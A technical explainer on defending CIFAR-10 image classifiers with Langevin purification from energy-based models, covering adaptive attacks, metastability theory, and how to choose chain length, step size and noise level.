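# How long to run Langevin purification: removing an adversarial perturbation without losing the image's class

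## Cleaning an image by sampling from a model of natural images

Langevin purification defends an already trained image classifier against adversarial attacks. Before the classifier labels an image, a random sampling process starts from that image and changes it in many small steps, guided by a statistical model of natural images. These steps should remove any tampering by an attacker. The main design choice is how many steps to run, because too few leave the tampering in place and too many can turn the image into a picture of something else.

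An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define the resulting adversarial example as an image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck, usually measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value and allow a change of up to 8/255. This is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The photograph looks the same to a person after the change, but the attacker can shift all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) at once in a coordinated way.

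The standard method for finding the shift is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any value that has left the budget. Ordinary classifiers have no resistance to this. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) trained a classifier that labelled 95.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

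One defense is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images from the start. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans its input instead. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, describe the purifier as a generative model, usually trained independently of the classifier and without class labels. A purifier can protect a classifier that is already in use, and in principle one purifier can serve several classifiers, while adversarial training must be repeated for each task. But these classifiers have learned only from clean images, so the purifier's output must still look like a clean image. According to Hill and colleagues, earlier transformations strong enough to remove a perturbation also greatly reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, and many defenders ended up retraining the classifier on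 transformed images.

### The energy-based model and the Langevin step

The model of natural images in this defense is an energy-based model (EBM). It consists of a neural network U that takes an image x and returns a single number, the energy. Low energy stands for a likely image. The exact relation is

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / C,

where p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to the image and C is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. An image whose energy is lower by 1 is thus about 2.7 times as likely. Training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images that the model itself generates, and it uses no labels at any point.

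Nobody can compute C, because it is a sum over every possible image. Langevin sampling gets by without it. The method needs only the slope of log p(x), which is −∇U(x), and the constant drops out of a slope. One Langevin step is

X(k+1) = X(k) − (τ²/2)∇U(X(k)) + τZ(k).

Here X(k) is the image after k steps. The gradient ∇U(X(k)) points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the image towards images that are more likely under the model. Z(k) is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn independently for each pixel value at each step. The step size τ is the standard deviation of the noise added per step, and half its square multiplies the gradient. *Stochastic Security* uses τ = 0.01, so the noise added to each pixel value per step has a standard deviation of about two and a half levels out of 255.

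Without the noise, the image would move to the nearest low point of the energy and stay there, and without the gradient, it would turn into static. When the two are combined in the proportion given by the formula, with a small τ, the image visits each region of image space approximately in proportion to its probability under p(x) over a very long time. A chain is one random run of K such steps from a given image. Two chains from the same image finish at different images because they use different noise.

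### One pass through the defense

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". The defender doesn't check whether an image has been attacked, and uses every image, clean or altered, as X(0), the start of the chain. The defender runs K Langevin steps, 1,500 in the main experiments of Hill and colleagues, and gives the final image to the classifier. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In practice the defender runs H chains in parallel and averages their scores, because the result of a single chain is partly random.

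The final image is a new one rather than a reconstruction of the original photograph, because every step adds fresh noise to every pixel and uses the gradient to reshape the result into something plausible. For the defense to work, the classifier must still label this new image "cat".

Hill and colleagues trained the EBM on unlabelled images and the classifier separately on labelled ones, and the Langevin step uses neither the classifier's output nor its gradient. If the chain keeps the class of a cat picture, it does so only because the energy happens to hold cat pictures near other cat pictures. This setup is easy to reproduce with other components. In *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2023) used it with their own EBMs and a separately trained classifier to test whether more computation on sampling during training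 yields a better purifier.

Natural accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the whole defense, purification included, labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. Natural accuracy matters because clean images also pass through the chain, and some are then mislabeled. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, natural accuracy was about 84%, compared with 95% for the classifier alone.

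### Two kinds of attack

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. The 1,500-step defense of Hill and colleagues had a robust accuracy of about 79% under one attack and 55% under another, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The milder attack is classifier-only. The attacker runs PGD against the classifier, ignoring the purifier, and then submits the resulting image to the full defense. This tests whether the chain can remove a fixed perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it.

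In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the purifier's network, step size and number of steps, but not the random noise of any particular run. The attacker wants to know how each pixel of the input affects the final label. This is difficult because tracing the effect back through 1,500 steps takes a great deal of memory, and because the effect differs from run to run. Athalye and colleagues provided a workaround for each problem. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient directly to the unpurified one. This treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, which is reasonable if the purifier's output resembles its input. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles the randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs. The combination, BPDA+EOT,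 is the main adaptive attack in the literature on EBM purification. Hill and colleagues used 50 attack steps with 15 chains at each step.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were hard to follow. Using these techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PixelDefend, a purifier built on a different kind of generative model, had its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reduced to 9%.

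Even so, BPDA+EOT treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients, and a poor approximation makes a defense look better than it is. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through the whole chain by recalculating each step when needed instead of storing it. Their attack left one EBM defense with about 6% robust accuracy at 8/255. Robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT is therefore an upper bound, and the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

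### From ten steps to fifteen hundred

Cleaning attacked images by Langevin sampling predates the use of EBMs for this purpose. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues, 2018) took the gradient of log p(x) that a Langevin step requires from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover a clean image from a noisy copy. When the noise is small, the difference between the network's output and its input is proportional to this gradient.

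They also immediately ran into the problem of losing the image's class. In one example, an attacker had altered a handwritten 6 so that it was classified as an 8. Plain sampling removed the traces of the 8 but moved the image into a neighbouring cluster of digits, and the classifier labelled it a 5. To fix this, they used the labels to train the autoencoder with an extra term for correct classification, so that each step moved the image towards likely examples of the class it probably belonged to. This version beat the label-free one on handwritten digits at every attack strength, but it failed on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier behind it correctly classified less than 1% of images under a PGD attack at the usual budget.

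Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, applied the idea to an EBM that was itself the classifier. Their model gave every image a separate energy for each class and predicted the class with the lowest energy. Before classifying, they ran 10 Langevin steps from the image and let no pixel value move more than 0.03 from its starting point. Hill and colleagues later objected that this limit preserves part of the perturbation however long the chain runs. Some caution was justified, though, because in Du and Mordatch's separate tests of image restoration, sampling changed the object in roughly 10% of cases when it started from an intact test image and in 30% when it started from a damaged one. Large numbers of steps also produced oversaturated images.

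Within the year, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) introduced a joint model in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They observed that the class scores of any classifier already define an energy for each image, which is lower when the scores taken together are higher. One network could therefore both classify images and model natural images, if it was trained for both. They tested the network with 0, 1 and 10 sampling steps from the input and found that robustness rose with the number of steps. They expected further gains beyond 10 steps but lacked the compute to attack longer chains.

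Hill and colleagues ran their chains for 1,500 steps, which several changes made possible. They separated the EBM from the classifier, which allowed a much smaller network and made sampling 20 to 30 times faster than in the two earlier models. They also removed the limit on how far the image could move, and changed the training so that images stayed realistic over the whole chain. The training change seems to have been indispensable, since the two earlier models gained only a little robustness when the same team ran them for 1,500 steps. Chain length also mattered, since even with the new model, chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack.

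The names for these lengths are easy to confuse because they vary between papers. *Stochastic Security* (ICLR 2021) uses "long-run", a term in its title, for chains of about 1,000 steps or more. Its successor, *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), reserves "longrun" for 50,000 steps or more and calls chains of about 1,000 to 3,000 steps "midrun". Both papers defended CIFAR-10 with 1,500 steps, which the first calls "long-run" and the second "midrun". The later terms are clearer for these two lengths. The papers differ less on "short-run", which means up to about 100 steps in the first and about 20 to 200 in the second.

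Running a Langevin chain for too long removes the image's class along with the perturbation. After enough steps, the chain reaches a random draw from the model's distribution that doesn't depend on the starting image. This guarantees that any perturbation is gone, but a chain that started at a frog would be about as likely to end at a truck as at another frog. Hill and colleagues call the guarantee "too extreme" for this reason. Purification needs a chain long enough to remove a small adversarial perturbation but short enough to preserve the class, which is possible only if the perturbation disappears faster than the class does.

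## Why a chain can forget the perturbation before it forgets the class

A Langevin chain loses its dependence on the starting image in two stages. In the first, which Hill and colleagues call metastable, the chain stays inside one basin of the energy, which it explores quickly but leaves only after a much longer time. While there, it can lose the details of the input image, including the perturbation, and still produce images of the same class. The defense relies on this stage. In the second, the chain loses all remaining dependence on the starting image, which they call memoryless behaviour.

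The defense operates entirely in this intermediate stage. Hill and colleagues found that every chain they could feasibly run still depended to some extent on its starting image, so none mixed fully. The defense's success therefore depends on how fast the chain forgets its starting point within a basin compared with how fast it moves between basins. For simple energies, a short calculation gives both speeds.

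### Steps can only remove information

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Let Y be the true label of the input image and X(k) the image after k steps. The step from X(k) to X(k+1) uses the energy gradient at X(k) and some random noise, neither of which brings in anything new about Y. The data-processing inequality then gives

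I(Y; X(k+1)) ≤ I(Y; X(k)).

*On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Liang, Mitra and Wibisono, 2024) starts from this inequality to study how fast Langevin chains lose their dependence on the starting point. The inequality holds for any property of the input, so it applies to the perturbation as well as the label. Later steps cannot restore label information that earlier steps destroyed.

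Accuracy can still rise, however. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Hill and colleagues, ten Langevin steps raised accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 95.9%, and 1,500 steps restored the correct label for most images from the classifier-only attack. This is consistent with the inequality because a classifier doesn't use all the information in an image. An attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, so it still contains information about the label, even though the classifier gets the label wrong. Purification loses some of this information but puts the rest into a form that an ordinary classifier can use. A classifier that already made the best possible use of attacked images would gain nothing from purification.

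### How an offset fades inside one basin

Near its lowest point, a smooth basin looks like a bowl. Take a single direction in image space, meaning one fixed pattern of change across the pixels, such as brightening the whole picture. Let x be the image's position along this direction, measured from the bottom of the bowl. If images in the basin have a spread (standard deviation) of σ in this direction, the energy is U(x) = x²/(2σ²), its slope is x/σ², and the Langevin step becomes

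x(k+1) = (1 − τ²/(2σ²)) x(k) + τz(k).

Now run one chain from a clean image and another from the attacked version, using the same noise in both. The noise cancels when one chain is subtracted from the other, and each step multiplies the remaining offset by 1 − τ²/(2σ²). After K steps, with small τ, the offset has shrunk by a factor of about

exp(−t/σ²), where t = Kτ²/2.

The quantity t is the running time of the chain, and each step adds τ²/2 to it. With τ = 0.01, a step adds 0.00005, and 1,500 steps give t = 0.075. The outcome depends heavily on σ, because the formula contains its square:

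| Spread σ of the direction | Share of the offset left after 1,500 steps | Steps until a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 460 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 1,840 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 4,140 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 11,500 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 46,000 |

The chain also adds noise, which could hide an offset that hasn't faded. Whether it does depends on how large the offset is compared with the random scatter of the chains. A perturbation that uses its whole budget of 8/255 on all 3,072 pixel values has a length of about 1.74 in image space. If it lies entirely in a direction with σ = 0.5, then after 1,500 steps, chains from the attacked image are centred 1.29 away from chains from the clean image, while the scatter within each group has a standard deviation of only 0.34. The two groups hardly overlap, and the perturbation is almost as easy to detect as before. With σ = 0.1, the centres are about 0.001 apart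 and the scatter is 0.1, so nobody could tell the groups apart.

Liang and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require an exact bowl. If the energy curves upwards in every direction at least as strongly as a bowl of spread σ, the information the chain retains about its starting image falls at least as fast as exp(−2t/σ²) once t is large. The exponent is twice that of the offset because the information depends on the offset's square. For energies that are convex but may be flat in places, they can guarantee only a decline proportional to 1/t, which is the actual rate for pure noise with no gradient. Their proof also bounds how much the outputs of chains from two particular starting points can differ, so it applies to the comparison between a clean and an attacked image.

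A direction is broad if large changes to the image along it raise the model's energy only slightly. The energy pulls the image back weakly along such directions, so perturbations in them survive a chain that removes perturbations in narrow directions. This may explain part of the gap in robust accuracy between the classifier-only attack and the adaptive one, since an attacker who tests each perturbation against the purifier will tend to keep the parts that survive. Hill and colleagues didn't sort their perturbations by direction, so this explanation is a conjecture.

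### How long a chain takes to leave its basin

To change the class, a chain usually has to pass from one basin to another. The simplest energy with two basins is

U(x) = h((x/a)² − 1)².

U has low points at x = −a and x = a, separated by a ridge of height h at x = 0. An image on the ridge is e^h times less likely than one at a low point, or about 20 times for h = 3. The curvature of U, its second derivative, is 8h/a² at each low point and −4h/a² on the ridge.

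A bowl of spread σ has curvature 1/σ², so near a low point the offset shrinks to 37% of its size (a factor of 1/e) in a time of a²/(8h). This is the relaxation time. For the average time to cross the ridge, Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews a formula known as the Eyring-Kramers law. For this energy, with the noise and gradient in the proportion that Langevin sampling uses, it gives

T ≈ 2π / √(8h/a² · 4h/a²) · e^h = 2πa²e^h / (√32 · h).

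The gradient pushes the image back towards the low point, so only an unusual run of noise can carry it over the ridge. Berglund describes escape as repeated attempts, each with a small chance of success. This chance falls exponentially as the ridge gets higher, so the average escape time grows exponentially.

With a = 0.5 and h = 3, the relaxation time is 0.0104, or about 210 steps at τ = 0.01. The average crossing time is 1.86, or about 37,000 steps. A chain of 1,500 steps runs for about seven relaxation times, which shrinks an offset to less than a thousandth of its original size, but this is only 4% of the average crossing time.

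Some chains still cross early. Berglund cites a theorem that exit times follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak, so the chance that a chain has crossed within K steps is 1 − exp(−K/K_cross), where K_cross is the average number of steps to cross. For K = 1,500 this is about 4%. Each step, including the earliest, carries roughly the same small risk of leaving the basin.

The Eyring-Kramers law becomes more accurate as the barrier rises relative to the noise, and h = 3 is not very high. In one dimension, Berglund also gives an exact integral for the crossing time. For this example the integral gives about 44,400 steps, so the law's estimate is 16% too low, and the share of chains that cross within 1,500 steps is closer to 3%. At h = 8 the law's error is only about 5%, and crossing takes about 2 million steps, so fewer than one in a thousand chains would change basin during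 purification. Raising the barrier from 3 to 8 makes the basin about 56 times harder to leave. It also shortens relaxation from 210 steps to about 80, because the sides of the basin become steeper.

For images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the crossing time depends on more than the height of the ridge. In the law for many dimensions, it also depends on how wide the pass is compared with the basin in all the directions other than the one of travel. A wider pass is easier to find, and the effect multiplies across dimensions. If the pass is just 0.1% wider than the basin in each of the other 3,071 directions, crossing is about 20 times faster. Measuring the energy at a few points between a cat and a dog therefore isn't enough to estimate the crossing time for real images. According to Berglund, the law for many dimensions wasn't proved until 2004, and the proof too concerns weak noise. *Metastability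 in reversible diffusion processes I*, by Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, derives exit times up to factors that tend to one as the noise goes to zero.

### The window between relaxation and crossing

Purification should work when the chain is much longer than the relaxation time and much shorter than the crossing time:

K_relax ≪ K ≪ K_cross.

In the double-well example, the ratio of crossing time to relaxation time is about 8.9 · e^h. It doesn't depend on a, the distance from each low point to the ridge, because widening the basins slows both processes by the same factor. Only a higher barrier increases the ratio, from about 180 at h = 3 to about 26,000 at h = 8.

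The same separation of speeds defines metastability in physics. *Statistical physics and beyond*, a lecture on metastability, describes transitions as fast within phases and slow between them, as when cooled vapour remains vapour for a long time before a random fluctuation creates a droplet large enough to grow. The lecture also expresses this separation in terms of rates, an approach it credits to work by Davies in the early 1980s. A chain's dependence on its starting point is a sum of many patterns, each fading exponentially at its own rate. In a metastable system, a few of these rates are very small and all the others are much larger. The slow-fading patterns record which basin the chain is in, and the faster ones are patterns within the basins.

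The window exists if the perturbation lies in fast patterns and the class lies in slow ones. There may be no window even when the barriers are high. In a direction with σ = 1, an offset needs about 46,000 steps to shrink to a tenth of its original size, which is longer than the average crossing time in the h = 3 example. No choice of K would remove such a perturbation while keeping the class, because the class would usually be lost first.

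A perturbation can also move the starting image over the ridge. The chain then relaxes into the wrong basin and produces a clean picture of the wrong class. Unless the chain crosses back, running it longer only makes that picture more convincing. With a = 0.5, the ridge is 0.5 away from the low point, so a perturbation of length 1.74 could easily cross it if the attacker could point all of it at the ridge. This value of a is only illustrative, and real basins may be much wider. Still, a full theory of the defense needs limits on both how close clean images lie to the ridge and how fast chains cross it.

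Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, proved a result about two time scales for the discrete-step Langevin algorithm. They studied it as a method for training models, so the chain moves through parameter settings instead of images, but the update has the same form. They fix a low point and show that, with high probability, either the chain is outside a small neighbourhood of that point at some moment within a short recurrence time, or it enters the neighbourhood by then and stays until an escape time that can be exponentially long in the number of dimensions. The recurrence time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is encouraging for images because they have many dimensions.

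The theorem doesn't apply directly to purification because it requires weak noise. The inverse temperature β, which sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise, must exceed a bound that grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. Hill and colleagues run their chains at β = 1 in 3,072 dimensions. At this noise level, a chain wanders widely around a low point instead of staying close to it. The theorem supports the general picture of fast settling and slow escape, but it gives no step counts for their model.

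### Accurate sampling without crossing

Two theoretical papers show that slow crossing between basins does little harm when the chains start from real data. Statisticians usually regard it as a defect because a chain that stays in one basin can't represent the whole distribution. Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*, consider a distribution made of several components, each with a single peak and a well-behaved shape. If Langevin chains start from a modest number of random samples of this distribution and stop early, their combined output is close to the true distribution, even if no chain moves from one component to another.

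When the components are far apart, each chain only has to mix within its own component, because the starting images already have the right proportions. If 30% of the images in a large collection belong to one component, about 30% of the chains start there. The proof shows that a chain from a typical starting sample behaves almost as if the other components didn't exist, and ends approximately at a fresh random draw from its own component. When two components overlap a lot, the chain moves between them easily, and the proof treats them as one larger component. The result was meant for generating samples, but purification needs the same outcome, a new image from the same group as the original.

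Koehler and Vuong also explain why stopping early can work better than running the chain until it fully mixes. A model learned from data can be accurate within each component and still assign the wrong weights to the components. A chain started from the data keeps the correct weights if it stops early, but takes on the model's wrong weights once it has fully mixed. In a one-dimensional simulation with two peaks, they started chains from 40 samples and used a gradient learned by a small neural network. The chains' distribution matched the true one after 200 steps, but not at the start or in the long run. In a 32-dimensional simulation, chains mixed well within their component at moderate times, but at long times some passed through the region between the components, where real samples almost never occur.

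A metastable region doesn't need to be a valley in the energy. One of their examples is an equal mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions, centred on the same point, with variances 1 and 2 in each direction. The energy has a single minimum at the centre and rises steadily in every direction. But almost all samples from the narrower Gaussian lie near a sphere of radius √d, and almost all samples from the wider one lie near a sphere of radius √(2d). The space between the spheres contains very little probability, and a chain that starts at the centre needs time exponential in d to reach the outer sphere. Similarly, it can be hard for a chain to move between two groups of images even if there is no energy ridge on the straight path between them.

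The running time in this first proof grew very quickly with the number of components, which is a problem for natural images because they may have a great many. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (Koehler, Lee and Vuong, 2024) replaced it with a result based on the chain's rates. If at most k rates are slow and all the others are at least α, then it is enough to start from a number of samples roughly proportional to k and run the chains for a time of about 1/α, apart from logarithmic factors and a short initial phase. The running time doesn't depend on the slow rates, and 1/α is the lower end of the window described earlier.

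Both papers assume that the starting images are random samples from the distribution, but attacked images are not. The guarantees hold for typical starting points and allow for a small set of exceptions, which an attacker looks for. Hill and colleagues found that attacked images have only marginally higher energy than clean ones, which makes them only slightly unusual under the model, but we can infer little from this about which basin a chain started from an attacked image will settle in. The theory therefore supports the claim that purification preserves the class of clean images much better than the claim that it recovers the class of attacked ones.

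### Whether the basins match the classes

Even a chain that stays in its basin can end at an image with a different label if the basin contains pictures of several classes. Hill and colleagues also state that the metastable regions of the EBM must align with the class boundaries that the classifier has learned. Each basin should therefore hold only one class, though a class may consist of thousands of basins. Crossing between two basins of frogs does no damage, but if a basin holds both frogs and trucks, the final class depends on chance. K is thus limited by the time the chain takes to reach a basin of another class, which may be much longer than the time it takes to leave the first one.

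Hill and colleagues say their experiments show that this alignment arises naturally. The evidence is the accuracy of the whole defense. The two networks were trained separately, with nothing to align them, yet natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84%. With the same settings, it was 92% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 52% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Finer classes should fit the basins less well, but classifiers also do worse on CIFAR-100 without purification. Using 1,500 steps and 150 chains per image, Crum and colleagues likewise found that most images from a classifier-only attack returned to their original labels.

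These results show that the purified images mostly end on the correct side of the classifier's boundaries, but not that basins keep them there, because a chain can preserve the class without any barrier. Suppose the energy is one broad bowl with σ = 1 in some direction, with frogs centred at +1, trucks at −1 and the classifier's boundary at zero. After 1,500 steps, a chain that started at +1 has a mean position of 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.37. It has less than a 1% chance of being on the wrong side because it has moved so little in this direction.

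Running longer chains could show which of the two explanations is right. After 20,000 steps, about 35% of chains in the broad bowl would be on the wrong side, compared with about 1% in the double-well example with h = 8. A lower barrier would be harder to tell apart from the broad bowl, since at h = 3 about a third of the chains would also have changed sides by then. If the class survives only because the chain drifts slowly, a perturbation in the same broad direction survives too, so the difference matters in practice.

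Accuracy is also a weak measure of how often chains change class, because scores are averaged over 150 chains. Most chains from an image can change class without affecting the final label. If 40% of the chains stayed in the correct class and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine, each wrong class would receive less than 7%, and the average would still favour the correct one. So chains could change class often even with an accuracy of 84%. A wrong label doesn't prove that a chain changed class either, because the classifier may also mislabel an image that the chain has distorted but kept in the right class.

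A direct test would follow individual chains, record when their class changes, and check whether the changes are rare, sudden and lasting, as crossings between basins should be. Hill and colleagues didn't map the basins of their model in this way. Their later paper, *EBM Life Cycle*, notes that the original EBM produced stable images for 100,000 steps or more, while the defense needed fewer than 2,000. The upper end of the window therefore only has to be well above the number of steps the defender runs.

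## Setting the noise and the step size

All the step counts so far assume a step size of τ = 0.01, and how far a given number of steps moves the image depends strongly on τ. Each Langevin step multiplies the noise by τ and the gradient by τ²/2, so doubling τ doubles the noise and quadruples the gradient's move. Independent random moves partly cancel, so after K steps the noise adds up to a standard deviation of τ√K, while a steady gradient adds up to K times its single move. A chain with twice the step size therefore needs only a quarter of the steps to produce the same total noise and the same total gradient move.

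The running time is t = Kτ²/2, so a larger τ reaches the same t in fewer steps. For example, t is the same for 6,000 steps at τ = 0.005, 1,500 steps at τ = 0.01 and 375 steps at τ = 0.02. The amount of computation depends only on K, since each step requires one gradient of the network, so the defender wants the largest τ that still gives correct samples.

### How large a step can be

In a bowl of spread σ, the factor 1 − τ²/(2σ²) that shrinks an offset at each step becomes negative if τ is larger than about 1.4σ, and the image overshoots the bottom. Above 2σ it lands further away after every step, and the chain diverges. Smaller steps also cause an error, because the chain settles to a spread of

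σ / √(1 − τ²/(4σ²))

instead of σ. The result is 3% too wide at τ = σ/2 and 15% too wide at τ = σ.

τ is the same in every direction of image space, so the direction in which the data vary least limits how large it can be. Each step adds fresh noise, so the final images vary by at least τ in every direction, however steep the energy is. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, therefore recommend a step size close to the standard deviation of the data in its narrowest direction. They tested this on two-dimensional distributions where that deviation was 0.15. Models trained with a step size of 0.125 learned energies close to the true ones, while models trained with 0.01 learned densities that were far too concentrated. The models trained with 0.01 also used fewer steps and different starting points, so the step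 size may not explain the whole difference.

For 32 by 32 images, they found that a step size of about 0.015 worked when pixel values ran from −1 to 1 (0.0075 on a scale from 0 to 1). Photographs contain smooth areas such as sky, where neighbouring pixels hardly differ, so the distribution of photographs is very narrow in some directions. The example code in a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), widens it by adding Gaussian noise to the training photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on the −1 to 1 scale. A comment in the code advises lowering this value until training becomes unstable.

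If a model's narrowest directions have a spread close to its training step size, the defender can't use many fewer steps by making each one larger. With σ = 0.01, the chain starts to diverge at a step size of 0.02, so the 375-step chain would fail even though it has the same running time as the 1,500-step chain.

### Why the defense uses the noise from training

*Stochastic Security* uses τ = 0.01 both to train the EBM and to purify images, because training fits the strength of the gradient to the amount of noise.

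Nijkamp and colleagues describe the balance between the gradient and the noise with two quantities: v, the average length of the energy gradient along a chain, and r = (τ²/2)v, the average distance the gradient moves the image in one step. If v is very large, the gradient overwhelms the noise and the chain descends to low energy. If v is very small, the chain wanders at random.

A settled chain satisfies the more exact condition that the average squared length of the gradient of U equals the average total curvature of U, which is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. For small τ, the noise in one step raises the energy on average by τ²/2 times the total curvature, and the gradient lowers it by τ²/2 times its own squared length. These two effects must cancel on average.

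The two moves can balance even when their lengths differ. In a bowl with σ = 0.1 in all 3,072 directions and τ = 0.01, the average gradient has a length of about 554, so it moves the image by 0.028 per step, while the noise moves it by 0.55. The noise move is 20 times as long, but the two can still balance because the noise takes a random direction at each step, while the gradient move always points towards the bottom.

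Training reaches this balance only if the chains contain enough noise. It lowers the energy of photographs and raises the energy of images from the chains. When strong noise keeps pushing chains away from realistic images, the network learns a gradient that pulls them back by a suitable amount. With too little noise, Nijkamp and colleagues found two other outcomes, depending on where the chains started:

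- Chains that started from photographs or from the results of earlier chains easily reached lower energies than the photographs. Training responded by flattening the energy until v approached zero.
- Chains that started from static learned a gradient just strong enough to cover the distance R to a realistic image in the K steps available, so that rK ≈ R. Adding steps made each move shorter and didn't improve mixing.

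In both cases the gradient has the wrong strength for proper Langevin sampling, which is why some image models are sampled with less noise than the formula requires. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) reports that the required amount swamped the gradient and ruined the images, and that a noise scale of around 0.01 gave the best results. A short chain with reduced noise can produce good pictures, but it no longer samples from exp(−U), so the model's density doesn't predict where a longer chain will go.

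### How much the noise can erase by itself

Judged only by its size, the noise seems sufficient to remove a perturbation. Without any gradient, the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.03 after 10 steps, 0.10 after 100 and 0.39 after 1,500. The perturbation changes each value by at most 0.031, so the noise is about the same size after 10 steps and about twelve times as large after 1,500.

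However, the attacker changes all 3,072 values in a coordinated way. Suppose an ideal observer knows both the clean image and the attacked one, sees the result of a noise-only chain, and has to guess which of the two it started from. The best method is to choose the closer one. This combines the evidence from all pixel values, and only the noise along the line between the two images can mislead the observer. A full-budget perturbation has a length of 1.74, compared with noise of 0.39 along that line. The observer errs when the noise exceeds half the distance in the wrong direction, so the probability of a correct guess is

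Φ(1.74 / (2 × 0.39)) ≈ 0.99,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The comparison with an ideal observer is relevant, even though a classifier isn't one, because the attacker picks a perturbation to which the classifier responds strongly. To reduce the observer's accuracy to 75%, the noise-only chain would need about 16,600 steps. By then the noise on each pixel value would have a standard deviation of 1.29, more than the range from black to white. An ordinary classifier couldn't classify such an image, although some later purifiers add heavy noise all at once and then remove it with a denoising network.

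The gradient must therefore erase much of the perturbation. It shrinks the offset, as in the relaxation calculation for a single basin, and keeps the noise from accumulating without limit. The next table gives the observer's success after 1,500 steps when the whole perturbation lies in one direction of spread σ.

| Energy along the perturbation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Flat, so only noise acts | 98.8% |
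| Bowl with σ = 0.5 | 97.2% |
| Bowl with σ = 0.3 | 91.9% |
| Bowl with σ = 0.2 | 75.0% |
| Bowl with σ = 0.1 | 50.2% |

A broad bowl is barely better than pure noise, but with a bowl of σ = 0.1 the observer can only guess. The narrow bowl also leaves less noise in the final image (0.10 along this direction, compared with 0.39), so the gradient both removes more of the perturbation and gives a cleaner image.

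These figures are for τ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The companion code of Nijkamp and colleagues uses −1 to 1, which makes a budget of 8/255 twice as large relative to τ = 0.01. If the defense follows that convention, noise alone is even weaker, and the observer would be wrong about four times in a million.

### Changing the noise without retraining

A defender could also try to erase more of the perturbation by raising the noise and leaving the gradient alone. The Langevin step then becomes

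X(k+1) = X(k) − (τ²/2)∇U(X(k)) + ητZ(k),

where η = 1 is the ordinary setting. This is identical to a proper Langevin step of size ητ for the energy U/η². The chain therefore samples, approximately, from a density proportional to exp(−U/η²), and η² acts as a temperature. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) uses the same relation, with the square root of the temperature in front of the noise. At η = 0.5, an image that the model rates as 2.7 times as likely as another becomes 55 times as likely.

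*Adversarial Attacks and Defense using Energy-Based Image Models* (Mitchell, 2022), a thesis that includes the work from *Stochastic Security*, describes long chains run at different values of η. Low values gave oversaturated images and high values gave noisy ones. Realistic images appeared only in a small window around η = 1, the value used for both training and defense.

The high number of dimensions helps explain why the window is so narrow. Suppose we measure the distance from the bottom of a 3,072-dimensional bowl along each direction, in units of that direction's spread at η = 1. At that setting, the squared distances add up to 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of only 78. At η = 1.1, the average rises by 21% to about 3,717, more than eight standard deviations higher. So 10% more noise moves the chain to images it would almost never produce at η = 1.

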